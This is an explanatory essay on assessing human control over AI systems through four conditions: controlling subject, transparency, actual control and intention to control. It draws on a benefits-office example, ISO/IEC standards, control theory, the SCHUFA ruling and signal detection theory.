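# Four tests of human control over AI systems: controlling subject, transparency, actual control and intention to control

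## What it means for people to control an AI system

Human control over an AI system means that a person or organisation can decide, within limits, what the system does. An employee who watches the system or a button that stops it is not enough to prove such control, although people who claim to have it usually cite one or the other. The employee may be unable to change anything the system does, and there may be nobody present to press the button.

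Suppose an AI system in a benefits office reads each claim and drafts a decision to pay or refuse it. A clerk then approves the draft or sends it back. The clerk handles 400 drafts in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, and approves nearly all of them. The office tells claimants that a human being controls the system. Whether that is true depends on what counts as control.

Four conditions have to hold:

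1. Someone identifiable is in control of the system, whether a person, a group or an organisation (the controlling subject).
2. The controlling subject has access to the facts about the system and its situation that it needs in order to decide whether and how to intervene (transparency).
3. The controlling subject can change what the system does, under real working conditions and before the harm is done (actual control).
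4. The controlling subject has a settled purpose to watch the system and to intervene when the situation calls for it (intention to control).

The clerk could fail any of these tests. A manager may have capped the number of drafts the clerk can send back, in which case the manager is the better candidate for controlling subject. The screen may show the decision but not the income figure behind it. A returned draft may go back to the same software, which produces the same refusal again. Or the clerk may have stopped reading the drafts months ago. These failures look the same to the claimant, but each needs a different fix.

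### Dennett's definition of control

In a 1984 book on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control by saying that A controls B if and only if A "can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants". *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a discussion card for project teams at the UK Ministry of Defence, quotes this definition and divides it into two requirements. A must have intentions about B's state or behaviour, and A must be able to bring that state or behaviour about.

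The definition requires control only within B's normal range, so a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. This leaves a gap for AI systems, because some of their worst failures may lie outside the range that anyone thought of as normal, and the definition does not require that A be able to steer B back from there.

Dennett's definition plainly includes actual control, since it says that A *can drive* B. The controlling subject appears only as the letter A. The definition gives no method for finding out who or what A is, and A need not be human. It is less clear whether the definition requires intention. Read strictly, "whichever … A wants" means only that if A wanted B in some state, A could put it there. A clerk who could reverse any of the system's decisions, but had never had a wish about one, would then control the system. The Ministry of Defence card follows the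 more demanding reading, on which A must actually have intentions. The fourth condition is stricter still, because it requires a lasting purpose to watch and intervene, while a passing wish would satisfy the card.

Dennett's wording does not mention transparency but arguably implies it, because nobody can reliably drive a thing into a chosen state without knowing how it works and what state it is in. The card makes part of this argument with an example from Deane Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022). A user who does not know that a device has an off switch, because nobody labelled it, does not control the device, though a better-informed user would. Baker's point concerns knowledge of the means, but the second condition also covers knowledge of the circumstances. A clerk may know exactly what both buttons do and still not know whether the claim on the screen deserves payment.

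### Controllability in the ISO/IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. This definition appears in their joint technical standard *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024) and comes from their earlier vocabulary standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022).

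The 2024 document is a technical specification that sets out a basic framework of principles, characteristics and approaches for making automated AI systems controllable and improving their controllability. ISO/IEC lists four areas: observing the system's state and moving it from one state to another; the process and cost of transferring control; the response to uncertainty during a transfer; and methods for verifying and validating the result. The specification applies to any organisation that develops or uses such systems, throughout the systems' life cycle.

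The word "automated" in the title is used as in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, where an automated system functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An autonomous system can modify its own goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. Much of what people ordinarily call autonomous does not meet this definition. The benefits system is automated because it drafts decisions by itself but cannot start handling tax returns on its own.

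According to ISO/IEC, a system is controllable if it can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it can accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. These conditions resemble transparency and actual control, but they cover only the system's capabilities, not whether the controller is able to use them. For example, a system can display its state accurately to a clerk who has only 72 seconds to take it in.

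ISO/IEC notes that the specification does not presuppose who or what is in charge. The specification defines a controller as an authorised human "or another external agent". It treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the controllability, and counts the second as an external agent. Monitoring software could therefore be the controller with no human present. The specification also defines an "out of control state" without reference to who is in charge, as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. By this definition, a benefits system that would obey any command is never out of control, even if nobody is still authorised to give it commands.

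Other fields define controllability in terms of people. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), from a glossary for automated mobility, explains that in road-vehicle safety the term means the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with help from external measures. Those people may be the driver, the passengers or others near the vehicle. The same car can therefore be more or less controllable depending on who is in it and how fast they react. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses "human controllability" much more broadly, to include the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene and override, the operator's awareness of the situation, the authority to make final decisions, regulatory oversight and audit trails.

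The wide sense is closer to what people want when they ask for control. But it doesn't help much in diagnosing failures, because a broken switch, an exhausted clerk and a missing regulator all count as failures of control. With ISO/IEC's narrow sense, one can say that the machine was controllable but the people around it failed to control it.

### Controllability and observability in control engineering

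Control engineers had exact definitions of these ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes Chong, who told fellow control engineers that the AI control problem comes from a "lack of controllability of machines" and is similar, at least in principle, to problems in control textbooks. Yampolskiy is far less hopeful and argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. The textbook definitions are useful either way because they distinguish what an operator can steer from what an operator can see.

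The standard linear model describes a system by a list of *n* numbers, its state *x*, which changes in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here u(t) is the input at step t, and y(t) is the instrument reading. The matrix A describes how the state would develop without input, B describes which parts of the state the input affects, and C describes which parts the instruments measure.

The system is controllable if, for every starting state and every target state, some sequence of inputs takes it from the one to the other in a finite number of steps. To find a test for this, apply the first equation n times over:

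x(n) = Aⁿx(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0) + … + ABu(n−2) + Bu(n−1)

The term Aⁿx(0) is the state the system would reach after n steps without any input. The operator's inputs can add any combination of the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B. The operator can therefore reach every state exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that its columns span n independent directions. Taking more than n steps does not help, because Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are combinations of the lower powers (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem).

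Observability is the corresponding property for the instruments. A system is observable if someone who knows the inputs and the readings can work out the starting state x(0). With the inputs at zero, the readings are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. They determine x(0) if and only if the matrix made by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ also has rank n.

Now take a system with two state variables, where A = diag(0.9, 1.1), B is the column (1, 0) and C is the row (1, 0). Written out, the equations are:

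x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.1x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

The product AB is the column (0.9, 0), so the controllability matrix has rows (1, 0.9) and (0, 0). Its rank is 1, but full controllability requires rank 2. The product CA is the row (0.9, 0), so the observability matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0), and its rank is also 1. The input has no effect on x₂, and the instrument readings give no information about it.

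If both variables start at 1 and the input stays at zero, after 50 steps x₁ has shrunk to about 0.005 and x₂ has grown to about 117. The operator's screen shows only x₁, which is approaching zero. The operator can also set x₁ to any value in a single step by choosing an input u equal to the target minus 0.9x₁. In the benefits office, x₁ might stand for the number of drafts waiting in the clerk's queue, and x₂ for the number of claims that the software closes as "incomplete" before they reach the queue, which rises by a tenth every week. The clerk can manage the queue perfectly without affecting the number of closed claims or learning that it is growing.

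A low rank is dangerous only if the part of the system that the operator cannot see or steer can do harm. Swapping the two entries of A gives A = diag(1.1, 0.9). Both ranks are still 1, but the operator now sees and steers the part that grows, and the hidden part dies away on its own. Engineers call such a system stabilisable and detectable, which are weaker properties than controllability and observability.

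Full rank also guarantees little in practice. Suppose B in the original example is changed to the column (1, 0.001), so that the input has only a slight direct effect on x₂. The controllability matrix now has rank 2, and the system counts as controllable. If x₁ is 0, x₂ is 1, and the operator wants both at zero within two steps, the inputs must be −6,050 and then 5,445. An operator whose dial runs from −10 to 10 cannot supply them. The rank condition ignores limits on the size of the input, and it allows up to n steps even where the harm arrives after one. The third condition is stricter because it takes account of real working conditions and time.

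Nobody can write down small matrices A, B and C for a large machine-learning system, and its behaviour is not linear, so the rank tests do not carry over as calculations, although their more general lesson does. The input u can come from anywhere, including the clerk, the clerk's manager, a scheduled script or an intruder on the network. Both ranks stay the same whichever of these supplies it, and even if u is always zero because nobody cares to supply an input. Engineering controllability therefore does not specify who steers the system or whether anyone means to. The first condition adds the controlling subject, and the fourth adds the intention to control.

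In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint with a different argument. They argue that engineering definitions suit a nuclear power plant, but that a political party or a school teacher can also be in control without the physical interventions those definitions assume. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they distinguish the entity that sets the goals from the system it uses to reach them. Under this definition, choosing the goals is part of being in control, whereas the equations take the target as given.

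Their definition also differs from the everyday one in not requiring control *over* anything in particular. In their view, humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They also observe that control is relative to a party and to a level, which applies to the smaller question of whether the clerk controls the benefits software. The clerk may have no control over the decisions on individual claims while the ministry that wrote the eligibility rules keeps control of the policy.

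### Controllable, controlled and overseen

Controllability is a property of the machine, but whether anyone controls the machine depends on what some person or organisation can see, do and intend. In a note on the transfer of control, ISO/IEC explains that giving a new controller a system's control points, such as a switch or a software function, does not mean that the controller applies any control. If the office gives the clerk a working override and a password, the clerk can control the system, but is still not controlling it if they approve every draft unread.

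Human oversight is the activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening in its work to reduce risk. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite for oversight, which is reasonable because if the system cannot accept an overseer's instructions, the overseer can only watch. But a system can be controllable without anyone overseeing it, and oversight does not guarantee control. For example, an overseer may read every draft and send back every bad one, but still not control a claimant's payments because the software stops them before the instruction arrives.

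Control can also exist without oversight. Suppose a dishonest employee rewrites the payment rules to favour friends, checks each day that the money has gone out, and corrects the rules when it has not. This employee meets all four conditions and so controls the system, but nobody is overseeing it, because the employee's purpose has nothing to do with reducing risk. Human control therefore does not guarantee that a system's use is safe or legitimate.

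It is debatable how much monitoring control requires. Many people would consider the clerk's checking of every decision the fullest form of control. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues instead that a good design should let users intervene when they need to, without obliging them to monitor in detail or intervene repeatedly, because people adopt AI systems largely to save themselves work. It adds that interventions can also serve as experiments through which users learn how far to trust the system. If this is right, a supervisor who looks at few drafts, but knows which ones to look at and can change how the software treats the rest, may have more control than the clerk who checks all 400.

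"Meaningful human control" usually means control substantial enough for humans to remain answerable for what a system does. The phrase reflects a worry that a person may have some control but too little. The Ministry of Defence card contrasts it with "bare control", such as a user has over an unmarked dial that sets left or right but not how far. According to the card, meaningful control need not be total, but it requires enough foreknowledge of what may happen. A police dog's handler has done nothing wrong if the dog is well trained and acts out of character because of a change that nobody could have expected, but may be entirely answerable if the change was predictable or the training was poor.

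The phrase came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaigning organisation Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems, and find that it reached talks at the United Nations within a year. They also find that it still has no universally accepted definition, so published lists of the conditions for control differ in what they include and in whether they start from the machine, the person or the goal.

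## Identifying the controlling subject

Several parties could be said to control the software in a benefits office. The clerk approves the drafts, the manager sets the clerk's workload, and an outside company built the software. An assessor has to choose one of them, or the office as a whole, because the tests of transparency, actual control and intention all examine a particular party. The choice can affect the results. The clerk's screen may show too little to judge a claim, while the manager's reports show enough. Similarly, the supplier may need only an afternoon to make a change that the manager cannot make.

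The assessor can find the controlling subject in four steps:

1. State which behaviour of the system somebody is supposed to control.
2. List everyone who can affect that behaviour.
3. Record what each of them can change, and at what stage.
4. Name the party that must pass the remaining tests.

### From a behaviour to a name

Step 1 needs to name a specific behaviour, not just "the system", because different people control different things that a system does. "The software refuses claims that meet the eligibility rules" is narrow enough. "The software closes claims as incomplete before they reach the queue" is a separate behaviour and needs its own list, which does not include the clerk.

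The list should include people who don't interact with the system while it is running. Writers on autonomous weapons have criticised the habit of looking only at the person who fires. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* also considers the control held by the weapon's designers and by the campaign planner who authorised its use in a particular area. An article in Just Security treats control as a series of judgments that developers, commanders and operators make throughout the weapon's life.

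For wrongful refusals in the benefits office, the record might look like this:

| Party | What it can change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The eligibility rules | Before use, and whenever it amends the rules |
| Supplier | The training data, the model and the inputs it accepts | Before use, and at each update |
| Benefits office | Which claims go to the software, and whether to use it at all | Before use, and at any time afterwards |
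| Manager | The clerk's workload and the cap on returned drafts | Daily |
| Clerk | A single draft, within the cap | Before the decision goes out |
| Claimant | The information in the claim | Before the draft, or later on appeal |
| Regulator | Whether and on what conditions the office may use the software | Usually after a complaint or an inspection |

The middle column should list powers that the assessor can verify in a contract, a job description or the software's permission settings. A legal duty is weaker evidence. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers of AI systems, but a deployer may lack the means to carry out its duties. A job title is also weak evidence. If the office fills the clerk's post with a temporary worker who has no training in benefits law, the assessor should treat the post as vacant.

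Chin and colleagues argue that one party can control others indirectly by setting suitable constraints and incentives. The manager never opens a draft, but the cap on returns affects how the clerk handles all 400 drafts.

Influence alone is not control, however. Chin and colleagues do not count achieving a goal as control if the outcome was certain anyway, such as making the sun rise. The assessor can therefore ask what would happen if the party did nothing. A manager who wants the software to process most of the week's claims by Friday gets that result every week, but it would happen without the manager too.

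A workable rule for choosing in step 4 is to name the party that can change the stated behaviour early enough to prevent the harm, without permission from anyone else on the list. The condition about permission has a parallel in moral philosophy. De Haan (2023), in *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, imagines that a neuroscientist has put a device in a man's brain that can block any change of intention. The man, John, notices that his boat leaks oil and tries to give up his plan to take it out, but the neuroscientist prevents him. Once the oil is in the lake, John thinks of a better way to save the fish than the one he has started. This time the neuroscientist lets him change his mind, and the fish survive. De Haan argues that even this success was not really up to John, because someone else could have prevented it at will.

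De Haan is writing about who can have moral duties. The device also acts on John's intentions, whereas a manager's cap only blocks what the clerk does. But the assessor has the same reason to look for the neuroscientist as for the manager, because if somebody else can stop a party from making a change, the party's good results depend on that person allowing them.

Suppose the manager lets the clerk return 20 drafts a day, and that returned drafts go back to the same software, which refuses them again. The clerk cannot fix wrongful refusals, and neither can the manager, because a higher cap would only send more drafts back to the same software. The office can, because it can move a whole class of claims from the software to its staff without asking anyone. The office is therefore the controlling subject for this behaviour, although it may still fail every other test.

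Sometimes two parties qualify as the controlling subject, for example when the supplier is also free to correct the model at its next update. The assessor should then test each party separately, without crediting one with what the other knows. Neither is in control if the supplier can see the errors but cannot act for another six months, while the office can act today but never hears about them.

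### Levels of control

Chin and colleagues use a delivery company to show how one party's control can operate within another's. The company sets the routes and uses trucks, drivers and management structures to deliver parcels on time and at reasonable cost. Each driver is part of the company's system but also sets goals, such as how to drive the route and hand over the parcels, and pursues them with a smaller system, mainly a truck and a journey plan. The driver did not design the brakes and can only check them, use them or report a fault.

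Who controls the truck depends on what went wrong. If parcels arrive late because the schedule leaves no time for traffic, the assessor should look at the company. If the truck runs a red light, the driver is more likely to be the controlling subject. If the brakes fail although the driver checked them properly, the assessor should look at the maintenance department or the manufacturer.

The clerk is in the same position as the driver. The clerk decides on individual drafts but is also part of the office's arrangements for catching errors.

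The higher party's control depends on the goals of the people below it. Chin and colleagues note that the delivery company can only reach its goals if the drivers' goals fit with them. If the office wants accurate decisions but pays the clerk by the draft, it gives the clerk a reason to work against it. The assessor should therefore record next to each name the level at which that party has control, such as single decisions, the running of the software, or the rules the software applies.

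### A person or an organisation

Chin and colleagues allow almost any party that can set goals to be in control, from a single person to a company or a research community. One of their examples is the field of mathematics, which pursues goals although nobody can say exactly who belongs to it. For example, it may or may not include retired mathematicians. The first condition is stricter because it requires someone identifiable. An assessor can't check what information an entire field receives, or contact the field to have something stopped.

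Choosing between an identifiable person and an identifiable organisation is harder. A person is easier to examine, since the assessor can watch the clerk work. But the clerk is there only during working hours, may resign, and has a password only because the office issued one. An organisation can sign contracts, hire staff and replace the software, and it remains after the clerk leaves. However, the office may be in control on paper when nobody on duty can intervene.

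The assessor should name as the controlling subject the smallest party that can make the whole change alone. If a clerk can pay a wrongly refused claim on the spot, the controlling subject is the clerk. If the payment also needs a manager's approval and a technician's access to the database, it is the organisation that can instruct all three.

When the subject is an organisation, the record should also list the posts through which it acts. De Haan describes the view of Raimo Tuomela and Pekka Mäkelä, two philosophers of group action, that a group has no body it can move directly and has only indirect control, through what its members do. The assessor should therefore write down who acts for the organisation, during which hours, and who stands in when that person is away, since the benefits office may have nobody on duty at night or on weekends.

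### Who took the decision in the SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to choose between two organisations in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA is a private German company that informs lenders and other contractual partners about people's creditworthiness. It calculates the probability, called a score, that a person will, for example, repay a loan. It does this by assigning the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming they will behave as others in the group have.

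A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the proceedings, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its partners made the decisions.

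OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already such a decision, or whether only the lender's refusal could be one.

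The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges considered the concept broad enough to include a calculated probability. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the question put to the CJEU already described it as automated. To assess the score's effects, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that much of the ruling depends on that finding.

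The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not have the information, so the applicant could be left without an explanation.

The ruling did not ban credit scoring. The GDPR permits such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The law firm Michalsons explains that the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption covered the practice. According to the CJEU, the safeguards in such a law must include the right to human intervention by the controller. The GDPR defines the controller as the body that decides why and how to process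 personal data, and the Wiesbaden court used the word for both companies in its question. If the score is the decision, the human who intervenes must be able to revisit the score, which points to SCHUFA.

The SCHUFA case shows why an assessor should not simply name whoever signs the final letter as the controlling subject. SCHUFA controls how it calculates OQ's score, but the bank controls how much the score counts, since it could lower its threshold or have an employee examine borderline applications. SCHUFA is therefore not necessarily the only controlling subject, and the assessor needs separate entries for the two behaviours.

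A bank that refuses credit "in almost all cases" where the score is insufficient may still be deciding mostly on its own files. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have insufficient scores and the bank refuses 980 of them. If it would have refused 950 of those based on its own files alone, the score changed the outcome in only 30 cases. If it would have refused only 200, the score changed the outcome in 780. The rate of agreement is 98% either way. To tell these situations apart, the assessor needs cases in which the bank's own information favoured the applicant and the score did not.

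*Who is controlling whom?* (2023), an opinion paper on AI in armed conflict, law enforcement and disaster relief, predicts that AI systems will become more important in these fields, both in supporting decisions and in making them, because people there often have to decide under stress, with little time and limited information. Someone in that position may have little choice but to follow the advice they get. The party that produces the advice is then the better candidate for the controlling subject, even if the product is called "decision support".

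### Control spread over many people

A long list of parties can hide that none of them is in control. Suppose the supplier needs new data from the office to correct the model, and the office needs the ministry's consent to release the data. The ministry consents only after the supplier submits a report explaining the fault, which the supplier cannot write without the data. Each party has a real power but must wait for another to act. The assessor should draw these dependencies as arrows between the parties' names. If the arrows form a circle and nobody outside it can order one of the parties to act, the assessor should enter "none" as the controlling subject.

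Treating all the parties as one group only helps if the group can make a decision. De Haan distinguishes organised groups, which have an accepted procedure for deciding, from purposive groups, such as a riot mob or two friends on a walk, which only share a goal. His argument about purposive groups starts from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account of joint commitment. If three people agree to do something together, they can normally only call it off together. If the plan turns out to be wrong, any one of them can still hold the others to it. Each member is then in the neuroscientist's position, with a power to block the group that the others never agreed to give them. De Haan concludes that such a group cannot have moral duties of its own, although its members can. A company avoids this problem because its members have accepted that the board decides.

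An accepted procedure may still not be enough for control. Suppose that five agencies share a fraud-detection system and agree that all five must approve any change. They count as organised, and they knowingly gave each other a veto. But if each agency independently has a 90% chance of approving a necessary change, the chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Under majority rule, the change would have about a 99% chance of passing.

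An agreement between agencies might let each one disconnect the system on its own, but not change how it works. Each agency would then be a controlling subject for stopping the system, but not for changing it. The record should therefore state the group's decision rule, who can call a vote, how long a vote takes, and what any member can do without one. If a group has no decision procedure and no member can act alone, nobody controls the behaviour in question.

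### An overseer who takes the blame

Some organisations name a controlling subject who has hardly any control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator is blamed despite having had little influence over what it did, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

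Suppose the office holds the benefits clerk answerable for every approved draft but caps the clerk's returns at 20 a day. If 40 of the day's 400 drafts are wrong, at least 20 wrong decisions go out even if the clerk spots every error. More training or closer attention could not reduce that number. Only the manager can reduce it, by raising the cap, and that works only if someone also fixes how returned drafts are handled.

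The assessor should record separately who has to answer for a failure and who could have prevented it. If these are different parties, the remaining tests apply to the one that could have prevented the failure. The assessor should also record the mismatch, because it may explain other findings. For example, a clerk who expects to be blamed for errors has a reason not to report them.

### Openly released models

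Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and can usually retrain it to behave differently. Before the release, the developer decides what the model learns and whether to publish it. Afterwards, the developer can't recall the copies, and nobody has to install any corrected version it publishes. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can enforce it only after finding the user, often after the harm has happened.

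After the release, it may therefore be impossible to say who controls the model as a whole, though it is often possible to say who controls a particular copy. If a hospital runs a copy on its own computers to sort letters from patients, the hospital is the obvious candidate. If it rents the computers instead, the hosting company may also be able to shut that copy down, in which case the company is listed as a candidate too, with only that power.

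If an unknown person runs a copy of an openly released model at home to write fraudulent messages, that person is in control, but the assessor cannot identify them. The entry should then be "unidentified" rather than "none", because an investigation might still find the person. For every openly released model, the assessor should record the version, the release date, who runs the copy under assessment, and what the developer can still change. The assessor will usually have to record that the behaviour of all the copies together has no controlling subject.

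### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

An AI system can also monitor another one and block its outputs. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the monitoring system could count as the controller. Chin and colleagues, too, accept that an AI system can be in control if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious.

To find a human subject, the assessor has to trace control back through any automated systems to the people who set them. Chin and colleagues describe a thermostat that keeps an office building within two degrees of 20°C. The thermostat regulates the temperature, but a person chose the target. Suppose a second AI system checks the benefits drafts and blocks any that it rates as probably wrong. An engineer at the supplier chose the threshold for blocking, only the supplier can change it, and the benefits office receives a monthly count of blocked drafts.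 The supplier then controls how strict the check is, even if the benefits office describes the check as its own safeguard.

Using a third AI system to check the second adds another layer without putting a person in control. For each layer, the assessor should record who set its rules, who can change them now, and who receives its alerts. If a monitor adjusts its own threshold, the candidate for controlling subject is whoever can reverse the change. If nobody can, no human controls what the monitor lets through, even though it may be working well.

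## Testing transparency

After naming the controlling subject, the assessor tests transparency by checking whether that party can see enough to decide whether and how to intervene. The information needed depends on the party and its decision. A clerk deciding whether to return a draft needs the claimant's income and the rule the software applied to it. A benefits office deciding whether to move a whole class of claims from the software to its staff needs the software's error rate for each class, but not the details of any single claim.

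Policy documents use the word "transparency" more loosely. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 84 such documents in which transparency was the most frequent principle. The paper finds that the word can mean helping users know when to trust a system, keeping records that let investigators trace a decision, exposing unfair bias, or giving people grounds to contest a decision. These aims are worthwhile, but records kept for a later investigation don't help a clerk who has to act immediately.

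### Four kinds of knowledge

According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, an overseer needs to be aware of the environment in which the system operates, its states, processes and outputs, the risks, and the available interventions with their likely consequences. For a test, it helps to sort what the overseer must know about the system and its surroundings into four kinds:

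| Kind of knowledge | Example from the benefits office | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's design and limits | The supplier trained the software on very few claims from self-employed people | The clerk trusts drafts about self-employed claimants as much as any others |
| Its present state | Since Monday the software has been using last year's income limits | The clerk corrects single drafts while the fault affects all of them |
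| The reasons for an output | The software counted a one-off payment as monthly income | The clerk sees a refusal but does not know which figure to check |
| The situation | A local factory closed last week, so many income records are out of date | The clerk approves a refusal that fits the records but not the facts |

In control engineering, observability covers only the system's present state. An overseer can also know why the system made a decision without knowing whether the decision is right, which matters more. For example, software may refuse a claim because the claimant earns too much, and show that reason on the screen. The explanation is accurate, but the refusal is wrong if the claimant lost their job last week.

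### Why publishing information may not help

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can succeed only if the relevant information is available to the overseers, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. Publication helps only with availability, and it doesn't help with that if the information arrives late or the overseers have to piece it together from several systems.

Suppose the supplier publishes a 150-page report stating that 10% of the software's drafts are wrong. The clerk has 72 seconds for each draft and no time to read the report. Even a clerk who knew it by heart would expect about 40 errors in the day's 400 drafts but would not know which drafts contained them. It would help if the report also stated that most of the errors concern self-employed claimants, provided the screen shows who is self-employed.

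Publishing the algorithm has similar limits. Methnani and colleagues compare it to looking through a peephole at a small part of the whole arrangement, because it leaves out the decisions and interests of the people around the system. Someone reading the benefits software's code, for example, would not learn that the office had started sending it a class of claims it was never meant to handle.

### A test with known errors

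*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist, which might include whether the overseer has received adequate training. This takes little effort, but an overseer can satisfy every item and still miss the system's errors. Researchers can instead measure how many wrong outputs people detect while monitoring a system. This gives direct evidence, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the study when the software or staff change.

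A small version of the second approach is enough to test transparency. The assessor mixes outputs that other people have already established to be correct or wrong and asks the overseer to flag the wrong ones. The overseer uses the ordinary screen but is rested and has plenty of time, with no cap on returns and no penalty for flagging too much. A clerk who cannot find the errors with ten minutes per draft will not find them in 72 seconds. If the clerk does find them, the clerk has access to the necessary facts, although detecting errors in daily work also depends on time and intention.

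The choice of wrong outputs can bias the result. Errors from successful appeals are easy to collect, but they include only those that a claimant noticed and had the energy to contest. It is better to have specialists decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's drafts. If this finds too few errors, the assessor can add known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the outputs and see whether the overseer catches them. To test for unfair outputs, the assessor must also choose a standard of fairness, as *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) points out.

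When the controlling subject is an organisation, the test should use the information that reaches the people who act for it. In the benefits office, the assessor could give the manager a set of monthly reports, some from months when the software mishandled a class of claims, and ask which months called for action.

### Measuring how well the overseer can tell right from wrong

The number of errors caught is a poor measure on its own, because a clerk who flags every draft catches every error. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of decisions under uncertainty, separates sensitivity from response bias, both of which affect that number. Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply the theory to human oversight, with an error in the system's output as the signal. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is the person's tendency to report an error, given how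 strong the evidence of one seems.

The theory assumes that the clerk forms an impression of how wrong each draft is. Wrong drafts look worse on average than correct ones, but some correct drafts look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest version, the impressions of correct drafts and of wrong drafts each follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. The clerk flags every draft that looks worse than some threshold.

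Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, measures response bias as the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks.

Nobody can observe these curves directly, but two rates from the test are enough to calculate both numbers. The hit rate H is the share of wrong drafts that the clerk flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of correct drafts that the clerk flags. Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0. Put the peak for correct drafts at 0, the peak for wrong drafts at d′ and the threshold at t. A share F of the correct drafts lies above the threshold, so t = −z(F). A share H of the wrong drafts lies above it, so t − d′ = −z(H). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives:

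d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint between the peaks is d′/2, so:

c = t − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose the clerk flags 60 of the test's 100 wrong drafts and 90 of its 900 correct ones. Then H = 0.60 and F = 0.10. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51.

At this hit rate, 40 of the 100 wrong decisions would go out even under good conditions. The checking also has a drawback in its false alarms, since 90 of the 150 flagged drafts were correct. The d′ of 1.53 means that the clerk can tell wrong drafts from correct ones fairly well. If d′ were 0, the clerk would flag both at the same rate. The positive criterion means that the clerk leans towards approval. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, the clerk would catch about 78 of the wrong drafts but also flag about 199 of the correct ones.

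Accuracy can hide all this. The first clerk judged 870 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, or 87%. A second clerk who flags only 21 of the wrong drafts and 9 of the correct ones scores 91%, and someone who flagged nothing would score 90%. The second clerk's d′ is about 1.52, almost the same as the first clerk's, but the criterion is about 1.57. To catch more of the wrong drafts, the second clerk needs only a reason to flag more readily, not better information than the first clerk has.

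No single pass mark for d′ suits every case, but the assessor can derive one from the error rates the office will tolerate. If the clerk must catch 95% of the wrong drafts while flagging at most 10% of the correct ones, d′ has to be at least 2.93. A clerk with a d′ of 1.53 could catch 95% only by also flagging 54% of the correct drafts. Telling this clerk to be stricter would therefore send too many correct drafts back to the office, so the clerk needs better information or more skill in using it.

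The assessor can vary the test to find the cause. If the clerk's sensitivity rises when the complete file is available, the ordinary screen leaves out something important. If an experienced adjudicator does well with the ordinary screen, it shows the necessary facts and the clerk needs training. If sensitivity is adequate but the criterion is high, the cause is probably outside the screen, such as a habit of making few returns because of the cap.

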